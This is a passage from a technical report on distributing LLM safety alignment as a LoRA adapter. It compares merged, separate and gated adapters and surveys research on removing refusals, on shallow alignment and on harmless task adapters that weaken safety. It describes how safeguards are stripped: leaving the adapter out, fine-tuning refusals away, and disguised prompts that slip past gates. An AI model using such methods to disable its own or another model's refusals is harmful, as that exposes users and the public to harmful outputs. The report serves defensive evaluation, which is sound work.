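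The loss can be much larger with quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible levels for each group of weights. Suppose that the levels in one group are 0.01 apart, the base weight is 0.03 and the adapter adds 0.004:

$$0.03 + 0.004 = 0.034 \;\rightarrow\; 0.03$$

Rounding has removed the adapter's contribution. If the adapter had added 0.006, the result would have rounded to 0.04, making the contribution two-thirds larger than B intended. A separate adapter avoids this second rounding because the server computes the adapter's correction at higher precision and adds it to the output of the 4-bit base.

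If C wants a small merged model, it should start from the 16-bit base, merge, and quantize last. Because the 16-bit weights don't sit exactly on the 4-bit levels, the adapter's changes survive quantization on average, with some random error. Another forum thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, quotes similar advice that people who have only a quantized base should convert it back to higher precision before merging. C could also keep the adapter separate and run it on a 4-bit base, which would take up about 35 GB. A reply in *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM* confirms that vLLM supports this, although a user in the same thread couldn't get it to start.

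B's safety results don't automatically apply to any of these versions. The forum reports concern general output, and a small average change could still affect requests that a model only just refuses. C should repeat B's refusal tests on the exact file it will serve.

### Recovering the adapter from a merged checkpoint

Merging doesn't keep the adapter secret if the base is public. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and compress the difference with the singular value decomposition that Wang used. Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, use this to turn fully fine-tuned models into LoRA adapters. They keep the $r$ largest pieces and divide each piece's size evenly between the two thin matrices:

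$$W' - W \approx BA, \qquad B = U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A = \Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^\top$$

Here $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold the first $r$ columns $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the decomposition, and $\Sigma_r$ holds their sizes $\sigma_i$. The method needs no training data or further training.

Vasani and colleagues tested it on three of Amazon's Nova models, fine-tuned on tasks such as medical exam questions and questions about financial reports. The rank-32 copies often scored within 1% of the full fine-tune and sometimes scored higher. The gap was larger for Nova Pro, the largest model, when answers to the financial questions had to match the reference exactly. It matched 62.5% of them after full fine-tuning, 55.2% with a rank-32 copy and 61.0% with a rank-512 copy.

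The rank-32 copies preserved 35% to 44% of the sum of squares of the weight difference, and the rank-512 copies preserved 68% to 78%. Both are far below Wang's threshold of 99.75%, but the copies still worked, at least on narrow tasks learned from examples. Vasani and colleagues didn't test refusals or preference training.

B's merged adapter would be easier to recover than any of these. The Nova models had changed in nearly every direction, whereas C's merged checkpoint differs from A's base only by the rank-16 product of B's adapter matrices. The first 16 pieces of that difference therefore contain everything except rounding error. The recovered matrices $B$ and $A$ may have different entries from the originals, but their product is the same, so they have the same effect on the model.

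B therefore can't rely on merging to protect a valuable adapter from copying when the base is open-weight. If A keeps the base private and it doesn't leak, someone who has only the merged checkpoint can't subtract the base to recover the adapter, and can't run the base alone. They could still try to train the refusals away.

### Adapters with a gate

An always-on safety adapter changes the answers to every request, including a child's arithmetic question. Switchable designs try to avoid this with a gate, a small network that estimates how risky a request is and sets the adapter's strength. *CLEAR* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary LoRA:

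$$h' = (W + g(x)\,\Delta W)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the signal entering a matrix, $h'$ is the signal leaving it, $\Delta W$ is the safety adapter's correction and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The server first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off. The gate computes $g(x)$ from the model's internal signals at three layers, and this value stays fixed for the whole answer. The researchers trained the gate on about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful, and trained the adapter only on the harmful ones, paired with safe responses.

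The tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with harmful requests from HarmBench and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The third column shows results on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| Version | Attack success rate (HarmBench) | Harmless XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1 | 66.8 |
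| Full fine-tune | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| LoRA adapter, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| LoRA adapter with gate | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5 | 63.6 |

The gated version scored 7.1 points higher on GSM8K than full fine-tuning and 6.7 points higher than the always-on adapter, with almost the same protection. But it had the lowest MMLU score of the four, so the gate still affected some harmless questions.

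How much a gate helps depends on how much harm the adapter does when it is always on. Here, an always-on rank-8 adapter lowered the mathematics score by more than 8 points. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, rank-8 adapters on similar models lowered scores on a different mathematics test by at most 1 point. B should first try to train an adapter with side effects that small, since a gate would then have little to improve.

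*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, from researchers at Apple, applies its adjustable blend to the scores for the next token, which come from the base model and from a small side network:

$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{safety}}\big]$$

The softmax turns the blended scores into probabilities. With $\lambda = 1$, the answer comes from the base alone. A classifier checks the request and lowers $\lambda$ if the request looks unsafe. This combination reduced Zephyr-7B's score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT by 93% and kept 98% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. An ordinary LoRA adapter gave the same reduction but kept 90% of the MT-Bench score.

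Without the classifier, the best setting of the same side network reduced harmful answers by only 45%, and relying on it more heavily quickly damaged conversation quality. The 93% figure may therefore partly reflect poor answers rather than clear refusals, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless harmful answers. A second version, which copied and retrained the model's last two layers, wrote better text and reduced harmful answers by 83% with no measurable loss on MT-Bench.

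The Apple design added less than 2% to the computation with the small side network and less than 8% with the copied layers. The classifier and the side network both use signals that the base already produces, so the design needs only one pass through the model. CLEAR's gate needs an extra pass over every prompt, which could noticeably delay responses to long documents, and the paper gives no figure for this. C would probably have to write its own serving code for either design, because the vLLM and SGLang manuals describe how a request can choose an adapter but not how it can set the adapter's strength.

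### When the gate misjudges a request

A gate can miss a harmful request or react to a harmless one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of C's requests is harmful, and that the gate catches 95% of those but also reacts to 5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would miss 50 harmful ones and interfere with 49,950 harmless ones. Customers will complain about the interference, and C may be tempted to make the gate less sensitive, which would make it miss more harmful requests.

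When the gate misses an unsafe request, the response depends on the underlying model. In CLEAR's main experiment that was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 88.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions on its own. Zephyr-7B had little safety training but could hold a conversation. A's bare base would have no trained refusals to fall back on. The gate would also turn B's adapter off for harmless requests, which is when customers most need its instruction-following. B therefore can't gate an adapter that provides all of the assistant's behaviour. It would need one adapter for general behaviour that stays on and a second, gated adapter for extra refusals.

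CLEAR's gate also separates requests less cleanly than its headline results suggest. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the probability that the gate scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one rose from 0.78 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.09 for the smallest model and 0.24 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many safe prompts must therefore have received nearly as much of the adapter as unsafe ones. The gate adjusts the adapter's strength by degrees, so C shouldn't expect the adapter to be fully off for harmless requests.

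The gate also gives attackers a single target. A request that looks harmless enough to get a low score bypasses the adapter, however well B trained it. *CLEAR* acknowledges that unfamiliar kinds of disguised request may get through this way, and its tests didn't cover multi-turn conversations. Since the gate scores only the prompt, it can't detect when an answer becomes harmful halfway through. C could reduce this risk with a separate filter on the model's output.

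### The case for each arrangement

| | Separate adapter | Merged checkpoint | Switchable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What C receives | Base and adapter files | One full-size model | Base, adapter and gate or classifier |
| Who can turn the alignment off | Whoever runs the server, and customers if C lets them name the base | Whoever can get the base | Whoever runs the server; a disguised request may also avoid it |
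| Weights for ten versions at 70 billion parameters | About 144 GB | 1,400 GB | Slightly more than separate adapters |
| Cost in speed | About 3% of throughput at 70 billion parameters | None | Under 2% to 8% more computation in the Apple design; an extra pass over the prompt in CLEAR |
| Characteristic failure | The base answers alone | Rounding changes the behaviour | The gate misjudges the request |

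Merging suits a host that offers one assistant and rarely changes it. It prevents the most dangerous failure in the running example, in which a typing error or a bad file lets a customer reach the base model without the adapter. But every update requires building and testing another 140 GB model.

A separate adapter suits a host that serves many versions or expects frequent corrections from B, because each correction is a 0.4 GB file. C should choose this option only if its server returns an error whenever B's adapter is missing. A switchable adapter makes sense when the underlying model is already an acceptable assistant and an always-on safety adapter has made it measurably worse.

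B's release format doesn't have to match how C runs the model. B can publish the adapter as a separate file, and C can merge it into the base model on its own machines. If C serves only B's assistant, it should merge at 16-bit precision, run B's refusal tests on the merged model, and keep the base model without the adapter off customer-facing servers.

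## Measuring how easily the alignment is removed

Firm B can train excellent refusals into its adapter, but it can't control whether anyone loads it. If people can undo every other form of alignment almost as easily as they can leave out the adapter, B loses little by shipping alignment as a removable file.

### What removal costs in three arrangements

When the adapter is a separate file, removing the alignment takes no work. The host starts A's base without loading B's file, and can do this by mistake as easily as on purpose.

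When C has merged the adapter and A's base is public, a user can remove the alignment by downloading the base and running it instead. A 140 GB base takes about three hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. The user doesn't need to train anything or have any skill beyond what running the merged model already required.

When the developer has trained the alignment into all the weights and kept the base private, removing it takes further training, though sometimes very little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), six training steps raised the share of test requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully from 1.5% to 87.9%. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris released a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that he had returned to base-like behaviour by updating about 0.3% of its parameters. Morris said that this approximates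 the original base's outputs but does not recover its weights (VentureBeat, 2025).

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements in *TamperBench*, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. For each pairing of model and modification, they searched over 40 training settings and kept the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. They could push all 21 models above 0.74, including five that researchers had trained specifically to resist modification.

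| Arrangement | What removal requires | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Nothing | The base |
| Merged checkpoint, public base | The base file | The base |
| Alignment in all the weights, private base | Some training compute and skill | An assistant with most of its abilities and few refusals |

A fully post-trained model whose developer also publishes the base belongs in the middle row, because nobody has to undo the training. The cost depends on whether the base is available and hardly at all on the rank of the weight difference. The table leaves out the cost of hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model, which applies in all three cases.

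### How a base responds without its adapter

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their aligned versions, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and its aligned version gave none. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the aligned version.

So even these base models didn't answer everything harmfully. *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. One commenter found that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% after the commenter added a short introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant.

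A model that only predicts text would refuse for at least two reasons. First, internet text contains many exchanges in which someone declines to help, so a refusal is a plausible continuation. Second, many recent "base" models were trained on more than raw internet text. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that Qwen2's developers mixed instruction data into base training, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, often with replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

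B shouldn't rely on any of this, because small changes to a prompt's wording or layout can change a base's behaviour a great deal. A's base may refuse most harmful requests in one format and few in another, and neither A nor B will have trained it to do either. The LessWrong test also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the answer, which misses some refusals and doesn't measure whether the remaining answers were useful.

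### How deep the alignment goes

The idea that post-training adds little to a base model dates from 2023. In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a base model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to answer in. Later that year, Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, uses only a carefully written prompt with a few examples.

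Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" meant, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that both sides could measure:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

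Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is a target score and $P$ is a program that may use the model. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, so the definition lets us compare all three by length. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound.

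The bounds are low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's base to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. Unaided, the bases tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For instruction following, all the bases reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 1.25 MB. B's 0.4 GB adapter is about 300 times that size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test refusals, so their results bear only on how small a program could rebuild the helpful part of B's adapter.

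Qi and colleagues did study refusals, and found them concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ already written out, and at each position $k$ compared the probabilities that the aligned model and the base gave to every possible next token $t$:

$$D_k = \sum_t \pi_{\text{aligned}}(t \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

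This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, one of them a refusal, and the aligned model gives the refusal a probability of 95% while the base model gives it 10%. Then $D_k$ is about 2.0. If a later choice between two words is 60–40 for one model and 55–45 for the other, $D_k$ is about 0.005. The measured curves were similarly high at the opening and much lower afterwards.

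A second experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they started the base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so alignment mostly had to make them begin one. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a rank-1 adapter can be enough for refusals.

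Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the model never learns to recover from a harmful start. In reward-based training, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful text later in the answer, so it is rarely penalised for doing so.

Some training methods produce deeper alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of preference training, which raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to assess a request before replying, which spread the effect of alignment across the assessment, so no single opening phrase accounted for all of it.

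Other work shows that even ordinary alignment reaches further inside the model than its outputs suggest. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), an aligned model's internal signals separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it. *Represented but misread* used checkpoints from every training stage of two models and traced a change in how they judged the authorship of texts to their early layers. This rules out the view that post-training changes only the last few layers, at least for this judgement, which is unrelated to refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence on refusals fits shallow alignment in selected models but does not show that safety as a whole is an appended filter.

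Deeper alignment has a limited practical effect for B. It should make the refusals harder to get around with clever wording, and perhaps harder to train away, but a host that leaves the adapter out still removes all the changes, deep or shallow.

### Whether a bare base is less useful to a wrongdoer

Without the adapter, A's base is somewhat hard to misuse through plain questions, but this helps B's case only a little. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a Llama 2 7B base asked plainly gave less useful harmful answers than a maliciously fine-tuned chat model, scoring 3.05 against 3.93 out of 5. But people could close that gap without any training. The results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest the same for harmless tasks, where a few hundred bytes made a large difference.

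The gap is probably wider for work that depends on skills learned in post-training. The best mathematics score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after its developer's post-training, though the post-training data included material for that test. Long tasks with tools depend even more on post-training. Someone who wants help with a multi-step project would get less from A's base model alone than from B's assistant with its refusals removed.

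A skilled wrongdoer's best option depends on what B's adapter contains. If it supplies the whole assistant, leaving it out loses the most useful part, so the wrongdoer would do better to keep it and train the refusals away. The pair then has the same weakness as any other open-weight assistant. If the adapter carries only refusals and the model underneath is already an assistant, the wrongdoer can leave it out and have the whole assistant without any training. A refusal-only adapter is therefore the easiest kind to defeat, even though it has the best evidence of working when loaded.

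### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers have usually assessed open-weight releases by measuring how often the released model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal rates are the wrong measure, because the people likely to misuse a model won't run it as released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, the team assumed that its safeguards would fail and measured what the model could do without them.

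The experiments assumed an adversary who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further, with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing time. One experiment only removed the refusals. With modest tuning, refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% while scores on general benchmarks held up. Other experiments also aimed to raise the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity as far as possible.

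The biology results show that testing the released model can be misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

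On most tests the modified model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored slightly above other open-weight models, but the comparison favoured it because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models equivalent training. They concluded that the release added little risk, and OpenAI went ahead. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each looked like a small step.

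The reassuring conclusion applies to a model from August 2025 and won't carry over to a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues note that leading closed-model developers have since warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that open-weight models trail them by only several months. The testing method still applies to stronger models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that anyone assessing an open-weight release test a reasonable range of modifications that a malicious party could make. For A, this means testing the base with a capable adapter that never refuses, because someone else can make one. Testing the base only with plain questions and no adapter would understate the risk.

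### The dispute over whether detachability matters

Some argue that a removable adapter adds almost nothing to the risk of open weights, because integrated alignment is already easy to undo. The results from Hossain and colleagues support this well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, arguing that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. Others reply that even a little work deters some people. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing and had to set aside versions that looked harmful but had lost the ability to do anything difficult, which is more work than a curious teenager will do.

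The teenager doesn't have to do this work, because someone else can do it once and share the result. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have already modified to disable safeguards. For a popular model, removing integrated alignment therefore also takes one download. This seems to me the better argument, but it is weaker for a specialised model that few people use, because someone has to care enough to make the modified copy and others have to find and trust it.

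The same side can add that many developers publish their base models anyway, in which case a detachable adapter makes no difference to a deliberate wrongdoer. But some bases, such as Qwen 3 32B's, have not been released. If A had planned to release only a finished assistant, publishing the base alongside B's adapter instead would make a model without trained refusals available for the first time.

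People on the other side argue from defaults. A finished assistant refuses unless someone changes it, while a base with a separate adapter refuses only if someone loads the adapter. Most people use software as it comes, so this extra step should matter. There is little direct evidence, because too few alignment adapters are in use to show how often hosts leave them out. A and B can also change the default by distributing a merged checkpoint or a loading program that stops when the adapter is missing.

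They also argue that the skill required keeps out the least capable wrongdoers. Wallace and colleagues needed experts and specialised data to raise gpt-oss's abilities in biology, so that does take a lot of skill. But teaching a model new dangerous skills is equally hard whether its alignment is in a removable adapter or built into the model. Removing refusals takes little skill, and even less once people share copies with the refusals already removed.

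Accidental omission of the adapter is a harder objection to answer. Integrated alignment can also fail by accident, and Hossain and colleagues treat harmless fine-tuning that erodes safeguards as a separate threat. But that requires someone to train the model, and it usually leaves some of the refusals intact. With a separate adapter, a mistyped name can remove all of them on a server whose owner wanted them and believes they are there. C can prevent this by setting its server to fail closed, but only if C is careful enough to do so.

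The remaining argument is that a removable adapter makes legal intent harder to prove. Training refusals away requires collecting data, running the training and saving a modified model, which is hard to do by mistake. A host that left out an adapter can plausibly say that it forgot. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models already pass through long supply chains where responsibility is hard to assign, and splitting the model in two adds another link. A licence that requires hosts to load the adapter would weaken the excuse, but it wouldn't bind anyone who never agreed to it.

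On balance, the sceptics are right about determined wrongdoers whenever a comparable base is already public, but wrong about careless hosts and about any base that its supplier would otherwise have kept private. Before arguing about principle, A and B should therefore settle whether A's base will be public in any case and whether the hosts they expect will run a server that stops when the adapter is missing.

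### Testing the pair with the adapter on, off and at partial strength

B can test all the conditions with a single extra number $s$ in the LoRA formula:

$$W_s = W + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

At $s = 1$ the adapter has the strength B intended, and at $s = 0$ the model is A's base. Values in between represent a gate that reacts weakly or a host that turns the adapter down. They only approximate a partly loaded adapter, in which some matrices are applied at full strength and others are not applied at all, so B should test that case separately.

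| Condition | Situation it represents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | The pair as shipped | Harmful answers, needless refusals, ability |
| $s = 0.75,\ 0.5,\ 0.25$ | A weakened adapter | A fluent assistant that has stopped refusing |
| $s = 0$ | A missing or omitted adapter | How harmful and how useful the base's answers are |
| $s = 1$, then further training in a secure setting | A skilled person who keeps the assistant and removes its refusals | The most the pair can do for a wrongdoer |

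B has to measure even the first condition, because post-training doesn't guarantee refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release, complied with about 70% of requests on a harmful benchmark.

The partial settings test whether refusals and helpfulness fade at different rates. Suppose that at $s = 0.5$ the assistant keeps 95% of its instruction-following score but refuses only half as many harmful requests. A customer wouldn't notice the problem, and C's ordinary monitoring wouldn't detect it. If B finds such a setting, it should tell hosts not to run the adapter below a stated strength.

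Every condition needs the same three measurements. For harmful requests, B should record both the refusal rate and a StrongREJECT score, because a base that rambles is neither refusing nor giving useful help, and the refusal rate alone would not show this. For ordinary requests, B could use the format of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which sorted the Beam model's responses to 100,000 real user prompts into four groups: 2.3% refused, 1.1% steered to another topic, 1.1% asked for clarification and 94.7% answered. For ability, B could run MMLU-Pro at every strength and a fuller set of tests at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. Hossain and colleagues found that when a modified model lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro, in 79% to 89% of cases it also lost at least 10% on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding.

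Testing the base model takes extra care because its answers depend so much on the prompt's layout. B should test several prompt formats, publish them, and report the most harmful result beside the average. One format should include a general instruction prompt of the URIAL kind, or the base will look safer than it is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, offer software for comparing what a safeguarded model refuses with what it can do once the safeguards are gone. They built it for chat models and say it may need changes for base models.

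B can then report the gap as two differences:

$$\text{harm gap} = H(0) - H(1), \qquad \text{ability gap} = A(1) - A(0)$$

$H(s)$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully at strength $s$, and $A(s)$ is its ability score. If the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested had been base-and-adapter pairs, their harm gaps would have been 68.6 and 83.3 percentage points. A large harm gap is most worrying when there is almost no ability gap, because anyone can then drop the adapter and lose almost no ability. A large ability gap gives honest hosts good reason to keep the adapter.

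B should publish the four numbers as well as the differences, since a gap of 60 points could mean 60% against 0% or 95% against 35%. It should also give the margin of error. With 330 requests, a measured rate of 68.6% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and a result of no harmful answers is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a service that receives thousands of harmful requests a month could give dozens of harmful answers, even with the adapter working as B intended.

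## Testing what happens when adapters are swapped, stacked or merged

B's tests cover A's base with only the alignment adapter attached. C's customers will also need task adapters. A hospital needs the medical-records adapter, for example, and a bank may need two task adapters at once. Each addition produces a model that neither B nor the task adapter's publisher has tested, and combining adapters can cause bad behavior even if each behaves well separately.

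### Three ways to combine adapters

Write $\Delta_{\text{align}}$ for the whole correction that B's adapter makes to a matrix, scaling included, and $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ for the correction from a task adapter. C can then do three things with each matrix $W$ of the base:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{swap:}\quad & W + \Delta_{\text{task}} \\
\text{stack:}\quad & W + \Delta_{\text{align}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} \\
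\text{blend:}\quad & W + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{align}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{task}}
\end{aligned}$$

Swapping removes the alignment entirely, while stacking keeps both adapters at full strength. Blending uses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so strengthening one adapter weakens the other.

C can store a stack as a single adapter, which it needs to do on a server that accepts only one adapter per prompt. It places the two $B$ matrices side by side and the two $A$ matrices one above the other. This reproduces the sum exactly, and two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32. Averaging the thin matrices separately looks similar but gives a different result (leaving out the scaling constants):

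$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

Each adapter now has a quarter of its strength instead of half, and the last two terms are untrained combinations of half of one adapter with half of the other.

### An illustrative example of interference

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model has a refusal score for each harmful request and refuses when the score exceeds 1. The base scores 0. B's adapter adds 3, so the pair refuses and passes B's safety test. The medical adapter subtracts 2.5. Its publisher checked only that it reads medical records accurately, and it passed that test too. When C stacks them, the score is

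$$0 + 3 - 2.5 = 0.5$$

and the model answers the harmful request. Swapping would give −2.5. A blend would refuse only if $3\lambda - 2.5(1-\lambda) > 1$, which requires $\lambda$ above 0.64.

If real models worked like this, C could measure each adapter once and add up the results. They don't, because a model has many layers and each one works on the output of the layer before. Take just two layers, with alignment corrections $S_1$ and $S_2$ and task corrections $T_1$ and $T_2$:

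$$(W_2 + S_2 + T_2)(W_1 + S_1 + T_1)\,x$$

Multiplying this out gives two terms, $S_2T_1x$ and $T_2S_1x$, that appear only when both adapters are on. In the first, B's correction acts on a signal that the medical adapter has already altered. Testing either adapter alone can't measure these terms. A real model also has nonlinear steps between its matrices, and firm A's model has 80 layers.

### How much harmless task adapters weaken refusals

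A task adapter can weaken refusals even if its training data contains nothing harmful. The clearest measurements come from *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) and *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025). Both groups trained LoRA adapters on already aligned models and counted the answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Harmless training data | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
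|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.0% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | General instructions (Alpaca) | 47.8% | 82.5% |

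The requests came from the DirectHarm benchmark in the first four rows and from AdvBench in the last two.

Some published figures are much higher, partly because of how researchers count. *Safe LoRA* (2024) also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and reports that the attack success rate rose from about 3% to 86.67%. It counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The average harmfulness of the answers rose only from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many of those successes can't have been very harmful. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters to sort news articles into categories, after which Qwen2.5 7B refused only 9% of AdvBench requests and Llama 3.1 8B only 4%. These figures may also overstate the harm, because a model that has learned to reply to everything with a news category would neither refuse harmful requests nor help with them.

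The damage also varies between models. When *Safe LoRA* trained Llama 3 8B on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate, attack success rose by only about 3 points. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they added some unsafe examples to get a reliable effect. C can't tell whether an adapter trained on harmless data is safe without testing it on the model C will use.

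In all these experiments, the alignment was in the model's full weights. If C trains its medical adapter with B's adapter switched on and frozen, the setup is mathematically the same, because training starts from $W + \Delta_{\text{align}}$. These results are a weaker guide if C downloads an adapter that someone trained on A's base model without B's adapter.

*You Snooze, You Lose* provides direct evidence on swapping. It put specialist adapters on seven base models with no post-training and measured an average attack success rate of 69.8%. The rate was 1.4% when the same adapters had safety examples mixed into their training data.

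### Projecting the adapter onto safe directions

Several repairs work on a finished adapter by comparing it with the change that alignment made to the model:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The idea is that changes along the directions in $V$ are compatible with alignment and changes in other directions are suspect. Safe LoRA multiplies each layer's task update by a matrix built from $V$:

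$$\Delta_{\text{task}} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\,\Delta_{\text{task}}$$

The multiplication keeps mainly the directions in which alignment changed the weights most. The method compares the update before and after the multiplication, and uses the multiplied version only in layers where the two point in very different directions. In its own test on Alpaca, this cut the attack success rate from 86.67% to 6.67%, and the model's conversation score rose slightly.

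CSULoRA uses the same difference but shrinks suspect changes instead of deleting them. It looks at both the input and the output side of each matrix, and leaves alone the part of the update that matches $V$ on both sides. It divides every other part by $1 + \lambda_b$, where

$$\lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{match}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

and each $E$ is a sum of squared entries. If the matching part holds 40% of the total and another part holds 30%, then $\lambda_b = 0.30/0.45 = 0.67$, and that part shrinks to 60% of its size. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on adapters whose training data was 5% unsafe. For Llama 3.2 3B, the attack success rate fell from 60.58% to 1.73%, and the score for following instructions fell from 83.0 to 79.2. For Gemma 3 4B the rate fell from 48.85% to 1.35%, and the score rose slightly.

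*Safe Pruning LoRA*, by Ao, Dong and colleagues, removes the adapter entirely from the layers that differ most from their projected versions.

These repairs have often done worse when other researchers tested them. Safe LoRA is the oldest, so it has the longest record:

| Tested by | Adapter | Before repair | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe LoRA* | Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% |
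| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 23.7% | 15.7% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, mathematics | 27.8% | 10.2% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen2 7B Instruct, mathematics | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, 5% unsafe data | 60.58% | 62.12% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 5% unsafe data | 48.85% | 4.04% |
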